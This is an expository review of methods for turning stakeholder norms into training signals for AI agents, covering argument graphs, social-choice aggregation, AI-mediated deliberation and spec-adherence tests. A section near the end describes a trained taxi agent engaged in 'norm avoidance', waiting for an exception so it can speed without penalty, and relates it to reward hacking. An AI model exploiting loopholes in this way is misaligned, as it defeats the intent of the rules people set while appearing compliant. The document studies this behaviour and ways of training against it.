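These results show that an agent can learn from verdicts based on argument graphs. They provide little evidence about whether the graphs help people deliberate, because Alcaraz wrote the stakeholder models by hand. The largest graph had four arguments, and a single rule with a few "unless" clauses would have given the same verdicts. A graph might let people see who objects to what and add an objection without rewriting the rule, but the experiments did not test either advantage.

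Larger graphs should at least be practical. Alcaraz reports that an ordinary laptop takes about 6 milliseconds to compute the grounded extension of a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks. Doing this at each of two million steps would take about three hours and twenty minutes per norm. A developer could reduce that time by storing the verdicts for situations that recur.

### Learning a graph from recorded decisions

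Few stakeholders will draw a graph themselves. ARIA, Alcaraz's algorithm for finding exceptions to a known norm, is designed to build one from a table of decisions. Each row lists the facts of a case and what someone decided.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a city has recorded 100 pick-ups. The drivers stopped on the road in 54 of the 60 cases with no car park nearby, and in 6 of the 40 cases with one. ARIA starts with a graph containing only the target, "the driver stops", and adds attacks one at a time:

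| Graph | Wrong predictions |
|---|---:|
| The driver stops | 40 |
| "Parking near" attacks "the driver stops" | 12 |
| "Passenger uses a wheelchair" attacks "parking near" | 7 |

The last line assumes that five of the six drivers who stopped despite a nearby car park were collecting wheelchair users, and that no other wheelchair user appears in those 40 cases. ARIA scores each graph as follows and looks for the lowest score:

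score = wrong predictions + number of attacks / (number of possible arguments)²

With ten possible arguments, the third graph scores 7 + 2/100, or 7.02. The fraction is too small to outweigh any difference in accuracy, but when two graphs are equally accurate, ARIA selects the one with fewer attacks.

A special argument, λ, lets facts count in favour of a decision. It attacks the target, so any fact that attacks λ helps to restore the target. One variant of ARIA also uses missing facts as arguments, such as "no cycle lane". Another adds arrows to represent support. Alcaraz compared ARIA and both variants with a support vector machine, a standard classification method, training each on 70% of each dataset and testing it on the rest. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, in per cent.

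| Dataset | Support vector machine | ARIA | With missing facts | With support arrows |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Congressional votes | 95.6 | 95.7 | Not reported | 95.9 |
| Breast cancer | 95.1 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Heart disease | 57.8 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 70.7 |
| Iris flowers | 96.0 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 93.5 |
| Wine | 99.1 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 96.7 |
| Thyroid disease | 93.5 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 97.0 |

ARIA's average accuracy is 91.5%, compared with 89.5% for the standard method, but it leads only because the standard method scored 58% on the heart disease data. On the other five datasets, ARIA averages 93.9% and the standard method 95.9%. The 58% is so far below the standard method's other results that the method may have been poorly suited to the way the data were prepared. ARIA therefore seems to give up little accuracy in exchange for a readable graph, but none of the six datasets records people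 applying norms.

A seventh dataset comes closer, with 200 cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should harm in an unavoidable accident. Alcaraz reduced each case to five facts: the differences between the two groups in numbers of people, children and animals, and whether each group was crossing legally. ARIA and the variant with support arrows both predicted 98.4% of the test decisions correctly.

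In one case, the car could save two people who were crossing legally or five who were crossing illegally. Both graphs led to saving the two. ARIA's explanation was that the two were crossing legally and the number of children was the same in both outcomes. The other explanation mentioned only the legal crossing, because nothing in that graph could override it. If the number of children had differed, the two graphs might have led to different choices.

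Two equally accurate graphs can therefore contain different exceptions, and the accuracy score does not show which exceptions people would defend. The graphs are still useful for discussion because a reader can spot the difference and ask about it. A developer who trained the taxi on either graph without asking the stakeholders would be choosing an exception for them.

Alcaraz also notes that one dataset may mix communities with different views of the same norm, and he leaves separating them to future work. If cyclists and taxi drivers judged the same stops, ARIA might produce a single graph that neither group accepted. He tested ARIA separately from the taxi, so it is not yet known how well an agent would learn from a graph that ARIA produced.

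### Facts, reasons and weights

Abstract graphs can seem to contain more reasoning than they do. The node "Is a taxi" only states a fact about the vehicle. The argument behind it is presumably that passengers need to board near where they are waiting and that a short stop does little harm. A cyclist may accept the first claim and dispute the second, but can only attack the node as a whole.

*Building Jiminy Cricket* uses fuller arguments, each with a starting fact, one or more norms and a conclusion. Liao and colleagues distinguish three ways to attack such an argument. The taxi examples here are invented.

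| Attack | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The conclusion | The taxi should not stop, because it would block an ambulance |
| Undermining | An assumption | The passenger is not waiting here but at the next corner |
| Undercutting | The step from fact to conclusion | Being a taxi does not justify a stop when nobody is getting in |

These arguments suit deliberation better, because people can see which step they disagree about. They also let the system explain a decision by tracing it back through the observation, the norms and the rejected objections. But someone has to write down all the steps. Alcaraz chose simpler arguments partly to reduce this work, and recommends that designers turn facts into arguments in a single step where possible.

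Arguments in a Dung graph also have no weight. Heavy rain, a large suitcase and a dark street may each be too weak a reason to justify stopping on the road, but people might accept a stop when all three apply. The graph can represent this only if someone adds an argument for the combination. Alcaraz describes other work of his that estimates the strength of reasons, which would let weak reasons add up. However, stakeholders would then have to discuss numbers again, as they did with the food donation models.

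### Adding reasons after training has begun

The stakeholder models contain only the arguments that someone thought of in advance. If nobody mentioned passengers with a broken leg, the taxi will learn to make them walk to the car park like everyone else.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that can learn reasons over time. It stores a set of reasons and an order of priority among them, from which it derives the agent's obligations. These obligations act as a shield that restricts what a reinforcement learning agent may do. When the agent gets a case wrong, a "moral judge" gives feedback on it, and the system updates its reasons.

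*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) illustrates this with an agent on a bridge. People may fall into the water, but if the agent hurries to rescue them, it may push others off the bridge. The judge first teaches the agent to prioritize the rescue over the safety of the people on the bridge. Later feedback reverses this order.

In the taxi example, when the first passenger with a broken leg appears, a judge could add "cannot walk" and rank it above "parking near". This is much closer to how people discover exceptions. However, the system treats the judge as an authority and does not record a debate between stakeholders. If the company and the police took turns as judge, each could reverse the other's last correction.

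### Agents that give norms as explanations

Agents can also exchange reasons while they learn. Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022), in *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, simulated agents that decide whether to let their owner's phone ring. Suppose Alice gets an urgent call from a relative during a meeting. Her agent lets the phone ring because its norms of ringing for urgent calls and ringing for family together outweigh the norm of silence in meetings. It then sends those two norms to the other agents as its explanation.

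Charlie's agent has no norm about family calls, but it has the one about urgent calls. If it gives that norm a higher value than the norm of silence in meetings, it accepts the explanation. Otherwise it sanctions Alice's agent, which then adjusts the values of its norms. The explanation directly affects the training signal because the agents learn partly from sanctions.

The researchers ran each simulation eight times for 10,000 steps. The table shows the results for agents that cared equally about everyone affected.

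| Type of agent | Actions that others saw as compliant | Average satisfaction score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed norms | 27% | 0.68 |
| Learns norms, gives no explanations | 56% | 1.21 |
| Learns norms and explains its actions | 89% | 1.94 |

The improvement is large, but part of it comes from how the simulation awards points. A neighbour in a library normally loses one point when a phone rings, but gains one if the neighbour's agent accepts the explanation. A real person might forgive the noise without enjoying it. The agents that gave explanations developed a norm of letting the phone ring for every call, which few people in a library would support.

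The idea could still help with the taxi. If a taxi stopped on the road and sent nearby vehicles the message "passenger cannot walk, no step-free parking", the owners of those vehicles could object to that specific exception. Their replies should be able to change the exception as well as the score, but in the phone simulation the only reply to a rejected explanation is a sanction.

### Who has to reveal their reasons?

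Pooling everyone's arguments creates a strategic problem. In a Dung graph, one unanswered attack is enough to defeat an argument, so seeing the other side's arguments first is an advantage. Suppose the company's model includes an argument based on a confidential contract with a car park operator. Once the police see it, they could write an attack that they would not otherwise have thought of.

In a conversation, the company could wait and mention the contract only if it had to. Formal models of such dialogues have rules about who may put forward what and when. Jiminy and π-NoCCHIO instead use everything in the stakeholder models at once. This is one reason Alcaraz expects cautious stakeholders to supply very few arguments. He suggests adding dialogue games, partly so that stakeholders would find the process fairer.

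Storing the stakeholder models is a further risk. Jiminy needs them while the agent is running, so someone with access to the device could read or change them. π-NoCCHIO needs them only for training, so the developer can then remove them and deploy only what the agent has learned. After an accident, investigators could reconnect them to find out which norms applied at the time. Alcaraz compares this to the police needing a warrant to search a house.

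This protects the company's secrets but hides the reasons from everyone else. A passenger whose taxi drives past her to a car park could not find out why, because the trained agent stores only expected rewards and violations. A reasonable compromise would be for the parties to publish the arguments and attacks and keep only the commercial details behind them confidential. The passenger could then read that "parking near" defeated the exception, and object that she cannot walk that far, without seeing the contract.

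### Could language models do the arguing?

Even a published graph may not help most passengers. Alcaraz acknowledges that formal dialogues are hard to follow for people who just want an explanation from a device. In his 2026 thesis, he suggests having language models conduct the debate in ordinary language, with a formal record so that others can check it. The University of Luxembourg lists a later project called Dialogue Jiminy.

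One role a language model could have here is to turn an existing graph into an explanation for the passenger, for example that taxis may normally stop but there is a car park 30 metres away. An engineer can check this explanation against the grounded extension. The arguments would still come from the stakeholders.

Alternatively, the model could generate new arguments for the stakeholders, which Alcaraz sees as a way around the limits of a fixed set of arguments. For example, when children are crossing near a school, it might generate an argument on behalf of the police that the taxi should drive on. This objection is sensible, but the police never made it, and they may have good reasons to prefer a brief stop outside a school to a taxi circling the block. The developer could label such an argument as the model's suggestion and exclude it from the training signal until the police accept it.

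## At what point should disagreement be settled?

If people still disagree about a norm after discussing it, someone can settle the disagreement when collecting norms, when writing them down, when training the agent, or only once the agent is in use.

Suppose 100 people score three rules from 0 to 10. Under rule A, the taxi never stops on the road. Under rule B, it may stop there if no car park is nearby. Under rule C, it may stop wherever a passenger is waiting. The drivers in this example drive ordinary taxis and would have to follow the same rule.

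| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 passengers | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 30 residents | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 20 drivers | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Mean score | 3.0 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Borda points | 60 | 100 | 140 |
| Lowest group score | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The same answers can support any of the three rules, depending on how the winner is chosen. C has the highest mean and wins the Borda count, which here gives a rule two points for each person who ranks it first and one for each who ranks it second. B wins if the aim is to protect the worst-off group, and A wins if residents have priority on their own streets.

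The mean and the Borda count can also produce different winners. If the passengers and drivers raised their scores for B to 9, B's mean would rise to 8.4, above C's. C would still win the Borda count, because nobody's order of preference would have changed.

### The case for an explicit rule

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that AI developers should use it. Developers who train one model on conflicting judgements are already combining preferences, usually without stating the rule they use. According to the paper, choosing a method deliberately should produce fairer systems, more accurate answers on questions of fact, and wider acceptance. The accuracy argument matters less for the taxi, since no fact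 would show whose convenience should come first.

However, the theory doesn't supply a neutral rule. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow set four conditions for a method of combining rankings. It must work for any set of individual rankings, produce a consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options without regard to a third. He proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always decides, meets all four. Designers usually give up the last condition, which leaves many possible methods.

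Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z. Z wins under the Borda count. X wins under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and counts again. Y wins under a third method, ranked pairs. Majorities prefer X to Y (12 to 11), Y to Z (13 to 10) and Z to X (15 to 8), so whichever option wins, a majority prefers another one.

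### Keeping or writing what people share

The earliest way to settle a dispute is to leave out the disputed norms, but this can decide it in favour of whatever the agent would do anyway. Collective Constitutional AI, for example, kept only statements that scored highly across Polis's opinion groups. If a stopping rule in the taxi example needed at least 5 points from every group, none would qualify, and the taxi would have no rule about stopping. Its reward for quick pick-ups would then lead it to behave much as it would under C.

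Another approach is to write something new that more people can accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups, usually of five people, who never talk to each other directly:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
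2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election combines the predicted rankings.
4. Participants rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system revises the statement using the criticisms, and participants rank the new versions.
6. They choose between the winning original and the winning revision.

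*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, an essay on the system, gives 32 as a typical number of drafts and names the Schulze method, a form of ranked voting, as one way to combine the rankings. Tessler and colleagues chose a rule under which near-identical statements do not split their support, so that the vote does not depend on how many similar drafts the model writes. When they removed parts of the system to test their effects, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements.

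This reverses the usual relationship between deliberation and training, because the researchers trained the models on people's preferences to help people deliberate, not to control an agent. Participants could also read the result and object to it within minutes.

### Did the groups find common ground?

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those written by a group member acting as mediator, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals, and their statements did not go through a round of criticism. Their statements were also shorter, though participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

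The criticisms helped. In the three main samples, participants preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. People might like a statement better just because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another test in which some revisions didn't use the criticisms. Participants ranked the revisions that used the criticisms above those that didn't.

Agreement also rose by about eight points on average after the sessions. Agreement here is the difference between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so an 80–20 split scores 60 points. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. This suggests that seeing the other side's reasons may not be enough, and that people also need a proposal to react to.

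The system's revised statements gave minority views more weight than their share of the group. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view. The first statements gave that view a weight of 29% by the researchers' measure, and the revisions raised this to 36%. Even so, participants' opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. This could be because the majority had better arguments, or because its position looked more like the natural compromise.

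Tessler and colleagues then repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Agreement increased again. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. This makes it less likely that the first results held only for the kind of people who volunteer for online studies, although the same team was still testing its own system in the same country.

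As with the public constitution, the main weakness for training an agent is that a statement can win approval without settling anything. Tessler and colleagues note that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes a "settled disagreement". Everyone might endorse "Some of us want taxis to stop at the kerb, while others worry about cyclists", but it does not specify whether a taxi should stop. To train an agent, the system would have to draft rules instead, with examples of what each one does.

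*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* warns that the model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, so the result could be unfair to them even if the predicted preferences are counted fairly. The essay suggests showing participants the predictions and letting them correct mistakes. It also warns that statements for very large groups could become bland, and that people who never meet may not develop trust or empathy. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Those relationships may matter as much as the wording of the rule if residents and passengers will have to share a street for years.

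### Merging views in the written norm

If no shared rule emerges, stakeholders can record each side's norm and add an order of priority. Jiminy and Alcaraz's system both use such an order when arguments alone don't resolve a conflict. If residents come first, rule A applies. Anyone can see whose norm won and ask why, and the parties can limit the priority to certain streets or hours.

But a priority order doesn't account for how much each side gains or loses. A strict priority for residents rules out moving from A to B, even though residents would lose 3 points and passengers would gain 6.

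Negotiation of the kind Murukannaiah and colleagues discuss can avoid some of these losses if the parties deal with several norms together. Suppose passengers care mostly about daytime pick-ups and residents mostly about quiet nights. Again with invented scores:

| Package | Passengers | Residents | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stops allowed day and night | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops allowed by day only | 7 | 8 | 56 |
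| Stops allowed by night only | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| No stops | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The product in the last column is called Nash welfare. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that it favours broad approval over options that benefit one group at another's expense. Here it selects daytime stops, which give each side most of what it wants. In the earlier example, multiplying the three groups' scores would select B, the only rule that no group scored at 0.

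Whether the parties agree depends on what happens without a deal. If the law would then ban all stops, residents get 10 points by refusing and have no reason to accept a deal worth 8. If each side thinks the city is equally likely to allow all stops or ban them, both expect 5 points and both gain from the deal. The fallback can therefore matter more than anyone's arguments. The parties should also record the trade, so that nobody later removes half of the bargain without realising it was given in exchange for the other half.

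### How training can become a vote

Developers who train on pooled comparisons may settle a dispute without noticing it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied training when the model cannot see something that affects people's choices, such as who is answering. They proved that the standard method then ranks options by their Borda count, which they define as an average probability:

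BC(a) = average over all options b of P(a preferred to b)

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and an equal chance of drawing any pair of options. It also assumes that the model can assign any score to each option, rather than having to compute the score from the option's features.

In the taxi example, 70% of people prefer C to each of the other rules. B wins 30% of its comparisons with C and 70% with A, averaging 50%, and A wins 30% against each of the others. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these figures gives C a score of about 0.58, B a score of 0 and A a score of −0.58. Training would therefore put the rules in the same order as the Borda count. The model would predict that 64% of people prefer C to B and 76% prefer C to A, although the true figure is 70% for both, because a single set of scores cannot represent two groups with exactly opposite rankings.

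Training on people's combined choices loses information about how strongly they hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This helps the majority a little, but low-income students may miss information that would make university affordable.

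Ignoring strong feelings can also be useful, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If the hidden differences between people vary in the same way for every option, ignoring strong feelings makes no difference, because training generally ranks the options in the same order as average satisfaction would. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can reliably recover that order from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

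### Copies, margins and amplified majorities

The Borda count's winner also depends on which options people compare. Suppose someone adds two slightly worse versions of B, and everyone ranks both just below it. C still wins 70% of its comparisons. B beats both new versions every time, A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time, for an average of 75%. B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about the original rules. Language models often write several versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but someone still has to decide what counts as a close resemblance.

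Training can then exaggerate the result. In the standard method, the probability that the trained model gives an answer follows this rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If a model starts by choosing the three taxi rules equally often, a β of 1 makes it choose C 53% of the time. A β of 5 raises this to 94% and leaves A, which 30 people ranked first, with less than a 1% chance. This would happen mainly because of a technical setting that those people probably never discussed.

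Real reward models also differ from the one in the proof because they score every answer with the same internal parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a mathematical result showing that, even if everyone prefers one answer to another, fitting all the other comparisons can make a simple model of this kind rank the two the wrong way round. Later work extended this to more complex models. The Borda result is therefore a good guide to what pooled training tends towards, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular model will match the Borda ranking.

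A developer can at least look for hidden disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In their dataset, some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the judgments weren't labeled by type. The ordinary model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to provoke one. A model that rated answers by the low end of their range did so for 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. In the taxi's case, the developer could tell from a wide range for rule C that people disagree about it, which the average alone wouldn't show.

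### Counting deliberately

Conitzer and colleagues suggest several points at which an explicit rule could settle disagreement. Developers could have a jury rank each set of answers, then combine the rankings with a chosen voting method before training the reward model on them. Or they could train a model to predict each person's scores and combine those predictions later. WeBuildAI's vote was an early version of this second approach, which lets the developer replace the mean with the lowest group score, and see B overtake C, without asking anyone to answer again.

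Asking each person more than one question would help too. If 70 people choose C over B and 70 choose B over A, anonymous answers don't show whether they are the same 70. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person isn't enough to determine which option should win under a more egalitarian rule, but two can be enough under certain assumptions about people's preferences.

Other methods avoid reducing preferences to a single score. A maximal lottery picks an option at random, using probabilities chosen so that no alternative would beat it on average. For Conitzer and colleagues' 23 voters, it would pick X with probability 3/11, Y with 7/11 and Z with 1/11. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method, applies the same idea to whole models. According to Halpern and colleagues, Nash learning's worst-case loss of average satisfaction is about as small as any method can guarantee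 from anonymous comparisons.

However, the lottery would not help the residents. C beats both other taxi rules by 70 to 30, so the lottery would select C every time. A lottery can resolve a cycle fairly, but helping a group that is always in the minority requires a different aim, such as protecting the worst-off.

### Letting behaviour differ

The last option is not to settle on a single rule at all. Pluralistic alignment aims to preserve several views in an AI system. A 2024 roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues distinguishes three kinds:

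- Overton pluralism presents the range of reasonable answers together.
- Steerable pluralism lets the system follow a chosen perspective.
- Distributional pluralism gives different answers in proportion to how common they are in a population.

A chatbot can do all three. It could set out the arguments for A, B and C if asked where taxis should stop, but a taxi cannot both stop and drive on. The taxi could follow C on 70% of journeys and A on 30%, but then cyclists would not know what to expect. Steering is more practical. The taxi would follow A on narrow residential streets and C outside the station.

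Who chooses the rule matters more here than it does for a chatbot. If each passenger could choose, nearly all would choose C, and the residents would bear the consequences. It makes more sense for the rule to depend on the street and the people affected than on the passenger's preference.

Research since 2025 has made it easier to keep several views through training. Halpern and colleagues describe a method, published by four of them that year, that trains a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the proportions in the data. Two models would be enough for the taxi example. One would rank C, B, A with a weight of 70%, and the other would rank A, B, C with a weight of 30%. Together they would reproduce every comparison exactly, which the single set of scores could not. Earlier methods usually sorted people into groups first, by demographics or by their choices, but this one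 doesn't need to.

By 2026, researchers could also adapt a shared model to an individual using a few of that person's preferences. Together with Zhang and colleagues' results, these methods show that training does not have to erase disagreement. They don't show how far a system should adapt to each user. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold.

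Separate systems also have risks. Conitzer and colleagues compare them to a dinner party that splits up so everyone can go to a restaurant they like. But splitting can divide people unnecessarily, a government may need one system for all its citizens, and systems with competing goals may come into conflict. For example, a taxi following C could stop in front of one following A and force it into the cycle lane.

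Agents could also report problems with the rules as they arise. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2020) proposes that agents request a change when, for example, following the current norms leads to conflict or breaking them repeatedly looks like the rational choice. Each request gives the context and the reason. Specialised agents draft a new norm and vote on it, and an authority called the "Oracle" must approve the result. If stakeholders filled that role, problems on a difficult street could prompt them to resume their discussion, rather than leaving the agents to settle a human disagreement among themselves.

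### Who gains by answering dishonestly?

Conitzer and colleagues point out that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonest answers. Suppose three people rate an answer at 3, 6 and 6. The mean is 5, but the first person can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. The median, the middle value, stays at 6 whatever low score that person gives. This makes the median a good way to agree on a single number, such as how close a car park must be to count as "nearby". It does not remove the incentive to misreport when people choose between several rules.

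Rankings limit exaggeration, since nobody can rank an option lower than last, but people can still rank a rival option dishonestly. If there were 35 residents and 65 other people, honest answers would give C 130 Borda points and B 100. The residents could make B win with 135 points by putting it above A, their real favourite. With 30 residents and 70 others, the same tactic would leave B at 130, still behind C's 140.

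Protecting the worst-off group gives small groups a particularly strong reason to exaggerate. If the 20 drivers scored B at 0 instead of 3, the lowest score for each of the three rules would be 0. If the mean then broke the tie, the drivers would get C, their favourite.

| Stage | What people can contest afterwards | How someone could gain by misleading others |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The statements that remain, and the omissions if the developer publishes them | Reject an acceptable compromise to keep it off the list |
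| Representation | Each norm, the order of priority and the terms of any trade | Overstate the cost of a concession |
| Training | The rule and weights, if the developer has kept individual answers | Exaggerate scores, misplace a rival or add copies of an option |
| Use | Which rule applies where, and who may choose it | Claim to belong to a community in order to get its rule |

Keeping individual answers makes it easier to investigate cheating, but also to identify the people who gave them. A resident may not want the taxi company to know that she voted against it. The developer could store names separately from the scores and let an independent body check for duplicate or false accounts.

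Settling a dispute late leaves more open to challenge, unless people learn the rule only when a taxi stops outside their home. Before training, the developer could show all three groups the table of scores and which option wins under each method. Passengers would then have to explain to residents why the decision should be based on the mean, and residents why living on the street gives them priority over someone who needs a lift.

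## Does the trained agent follow what was agreed, and can the agreement be changed?

Suppose the passengers, residents and drivers agree on rule B, which lets a taxi stop on the road if no car park is nearby. The trained taxi may still do something none of them wanted. They may have written down something other than what they meant, the training signal may not match the written rule, or the taxi may not have learned what the signal rewards.

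### Locating the fault

| Gap | What to compare | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Between meaning and record | People's own verdicts on new cases, and the verdicts they reach by applying the written rule | Residents meant a car park that the passenger can walk to, but the rule gives only a distance |
| Between record and training signal | A careful reader's verdicts, and the scores the agent receives in training | The rule bans driving above 50 km/h, but the program also penalises exactly 50 |
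| Between signal and behaviour | What the signal rewards, and what the agent does in tests | The taxi still stops illegally on a type of street that the simulation left out |

To check whether the recorded rule matches what residents meant, a developer can ask them to judge new stops before they see how the rule applies. Some stops should appear twice to show where residents contradict themselves, since rewriting the rule will not fix those inconsistencies.

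If a language model produces the training signal, several models can apply the same rule to the same cases and their verdicts can be compared. He et al. did this with 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Revising ambiguous rules made the verdicts significantly more consistent. So did a separate change, giving the judge models instructions on how to interpret the rules, much as courts follow conventions for reading statutes. But the models can also agree on a reading that no resident had in mind, so someone still has to check their verdicts against people's own.

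Behaviour is easiest to check in a simulation, where a program can count violations at every step. The developer should also show people what the agent does and ask whether they accept it, because a fault in a rule and a fault in the agent's behaviour can cancel out. For example, if a rule is stricter than residents meant and the taxi occasionally breaks it, they may be happy with the result.

### The taxi that waited for evening

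A taxi can defeat the purpose of a norm without violating it. One of Alcaraz's trained taxis waited, without penalty, until an evening exception let it drive fast. The company's stakeholder model treated any taxi carrying a passenger in the evening as late, and late taxis were exempt from the speed limit. The taxi's score fits a final journey of nine fast steps, each losing half a point less than a slow one, so waiting gained it about 4.5 points out of 140.5.

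Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, which means formally obeying a norm while getting around its purpose. Some people did the same during the COVID-19 lockdowns when they adopted dogs partly because dog owners could go outside. Alcaraz distinguishes norm avoidance from reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward and performs its real task badly. The taxi, by contrast, did deliver its passenger, though not in the way its designer expected.

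The violation signal cannot detect this. Alcaraz calculates it from two other signals:

violation = min(0, compliance − defeat)

Compliance is −1 if the agent does not do what the norm says, and defeat is −1 if an exception applies. Both are otherwise 0. The score is min(0, compliance − defeat), so a taxi that speeds without an exception scores min(0, −1 − 0) = −1. If it speeds in the evening, when the exception applies, it scores min(0, −1 + 1) = 0, whether traffic delayed it or it waited for the exception.

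The record is partly at fault. The company presumably cared about passengers who were running late, but its model included only the time of day and whether the taxi had a passenger. Comparing the journey with the time the passenger asked for would close this loophole, although a trained agent might find another.

### When is it legitimate to use an exception?

An agent that never used an exception would make it pointless to agree on any. Alcaraz's definition therefore asks how the exception came about. If an agent does not do what a norm says while an exception applies, this is acceptable in either of two situations:

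- Something outside the agent's control created the exception, and the agent cannot reach its goal while complying with the norm.
- The agent created the exception on the way to a goal it was pursuing by compliant means, and no other compliant route would have avoided creating it.

Anything else is norm avoidance. The formal wording in the thesis requires both conditions, but its test cases accept either, which is the more sensible reading.

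In one of these cases, a household's software may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has taken less than the optimal amount from a shared local pool. Software that takes less in order to buy and store cheap electricity is avoiding the norm. If it takes less in order to share with the neighbours, Alcaraz thinks it may then make the same purchase.

However, the definition is too strict for some exceptions. In another of Alcaraz's cases, an exception lets a car drive on the pavement when an obstacle blocks the road, but the car should take a longer route if one exists. That makes sense for pavements, but the same reasoning would send the taxi to a car park two kilometres away when there is none nearby, because that route also complies with the ban on stopping. The company negotiated its exception to avoid such detours. The parties should therefore say whether each exception is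 an ordinary permission or a last resort. Alcaraz acknowledges that computation alone cannot easily make a similar distinction, between a true exception and a duty that something else outweighs.

### Training against norm avoidance

Alcaraz holds an agent responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. The agent learns to estimate how often it will fail to comply under exceptions it caused. It then uses strict lexicographic selection, with additional estimates besides those of reward and violations.

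| Method | Order of priorities | Cases handled correctly |
|---|---|---:|
| Reward only | Reward | 1 of 6 |
| Lex | Violations, non-compliance under exceptions the agent caused, reward | 4 of 6 |
| Lex-C | Violations, non-compliance under exceptions the agent caused, goals reached, all non-compliance, reward | 5 of 6 |
| Lex-O | The same as Lex-C, but excusing exceptions that arose from pursuing another goal by compliant means | 6 of 6 |

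Lex drove on the pavement even when a longer legal route existed, because it had not caused the obstruction. Lex and Lex-C both refused to buy electricity after sharing with the neighbours. Alcaraz accepts that some designers may prefer this refusal, and suggests Lex-C for them.

Lex-O's perfect score shows that it implements the definition, but doesn't show whether people would agree with its verdicts. Alcaraz designed the six cases to match the definition's categories, and each has only a few states and no uncertainty about the outcomes of actions. Lex-C and Lex-O also need a designer to label the agent's goals. The evaluation did not include the taxi grid, but all three methods should remove the benefit of waiting for evening, since an earlier pick-up would have made the exception less likely.

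None of the methods covers agents that create exceptions for each other. One taxi could block a road so that the next is allowed to drive on the pavement, and neither would be responsible for its own exception.

### Do language models follow their specifications?

Rule violations in conversations are not counted automatically, so researchers usually have language models judge whether an answer follows the rules. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) set the minimum standard that a developer's model should satisfy the developer's published rules when judged by the developer's own model. They divided documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements, generated 20 test requests for each, and tested 16 models from six developers.

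By the minimum standard, Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. The researchers chose a mix of easy and difficult requests, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use. Google's score is also hard to interpret because its rules came from Sparrow, a chatbot described in 2022. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, points out that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models.

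A model can also score low because of a flaw in the text. Under one OpenAI statement, the model should try to prevent imminent harm but also give only generic advice with a disclaimer. The judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could have prevented the harm. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these failures to the wording. If a developer used these verdicts for training, the model would learn to withhold instructions that might save someone's life.

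OpenAI has since published its own test, which uses 596 short conversations to cover 225 clauses of its Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passes if its median grade is 6 or 7. The pass rate rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, while the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. Some improvement is expected because the Model Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models. Most of the conversations are simple and everyday, and the scores do not weight serious failures more heavily.

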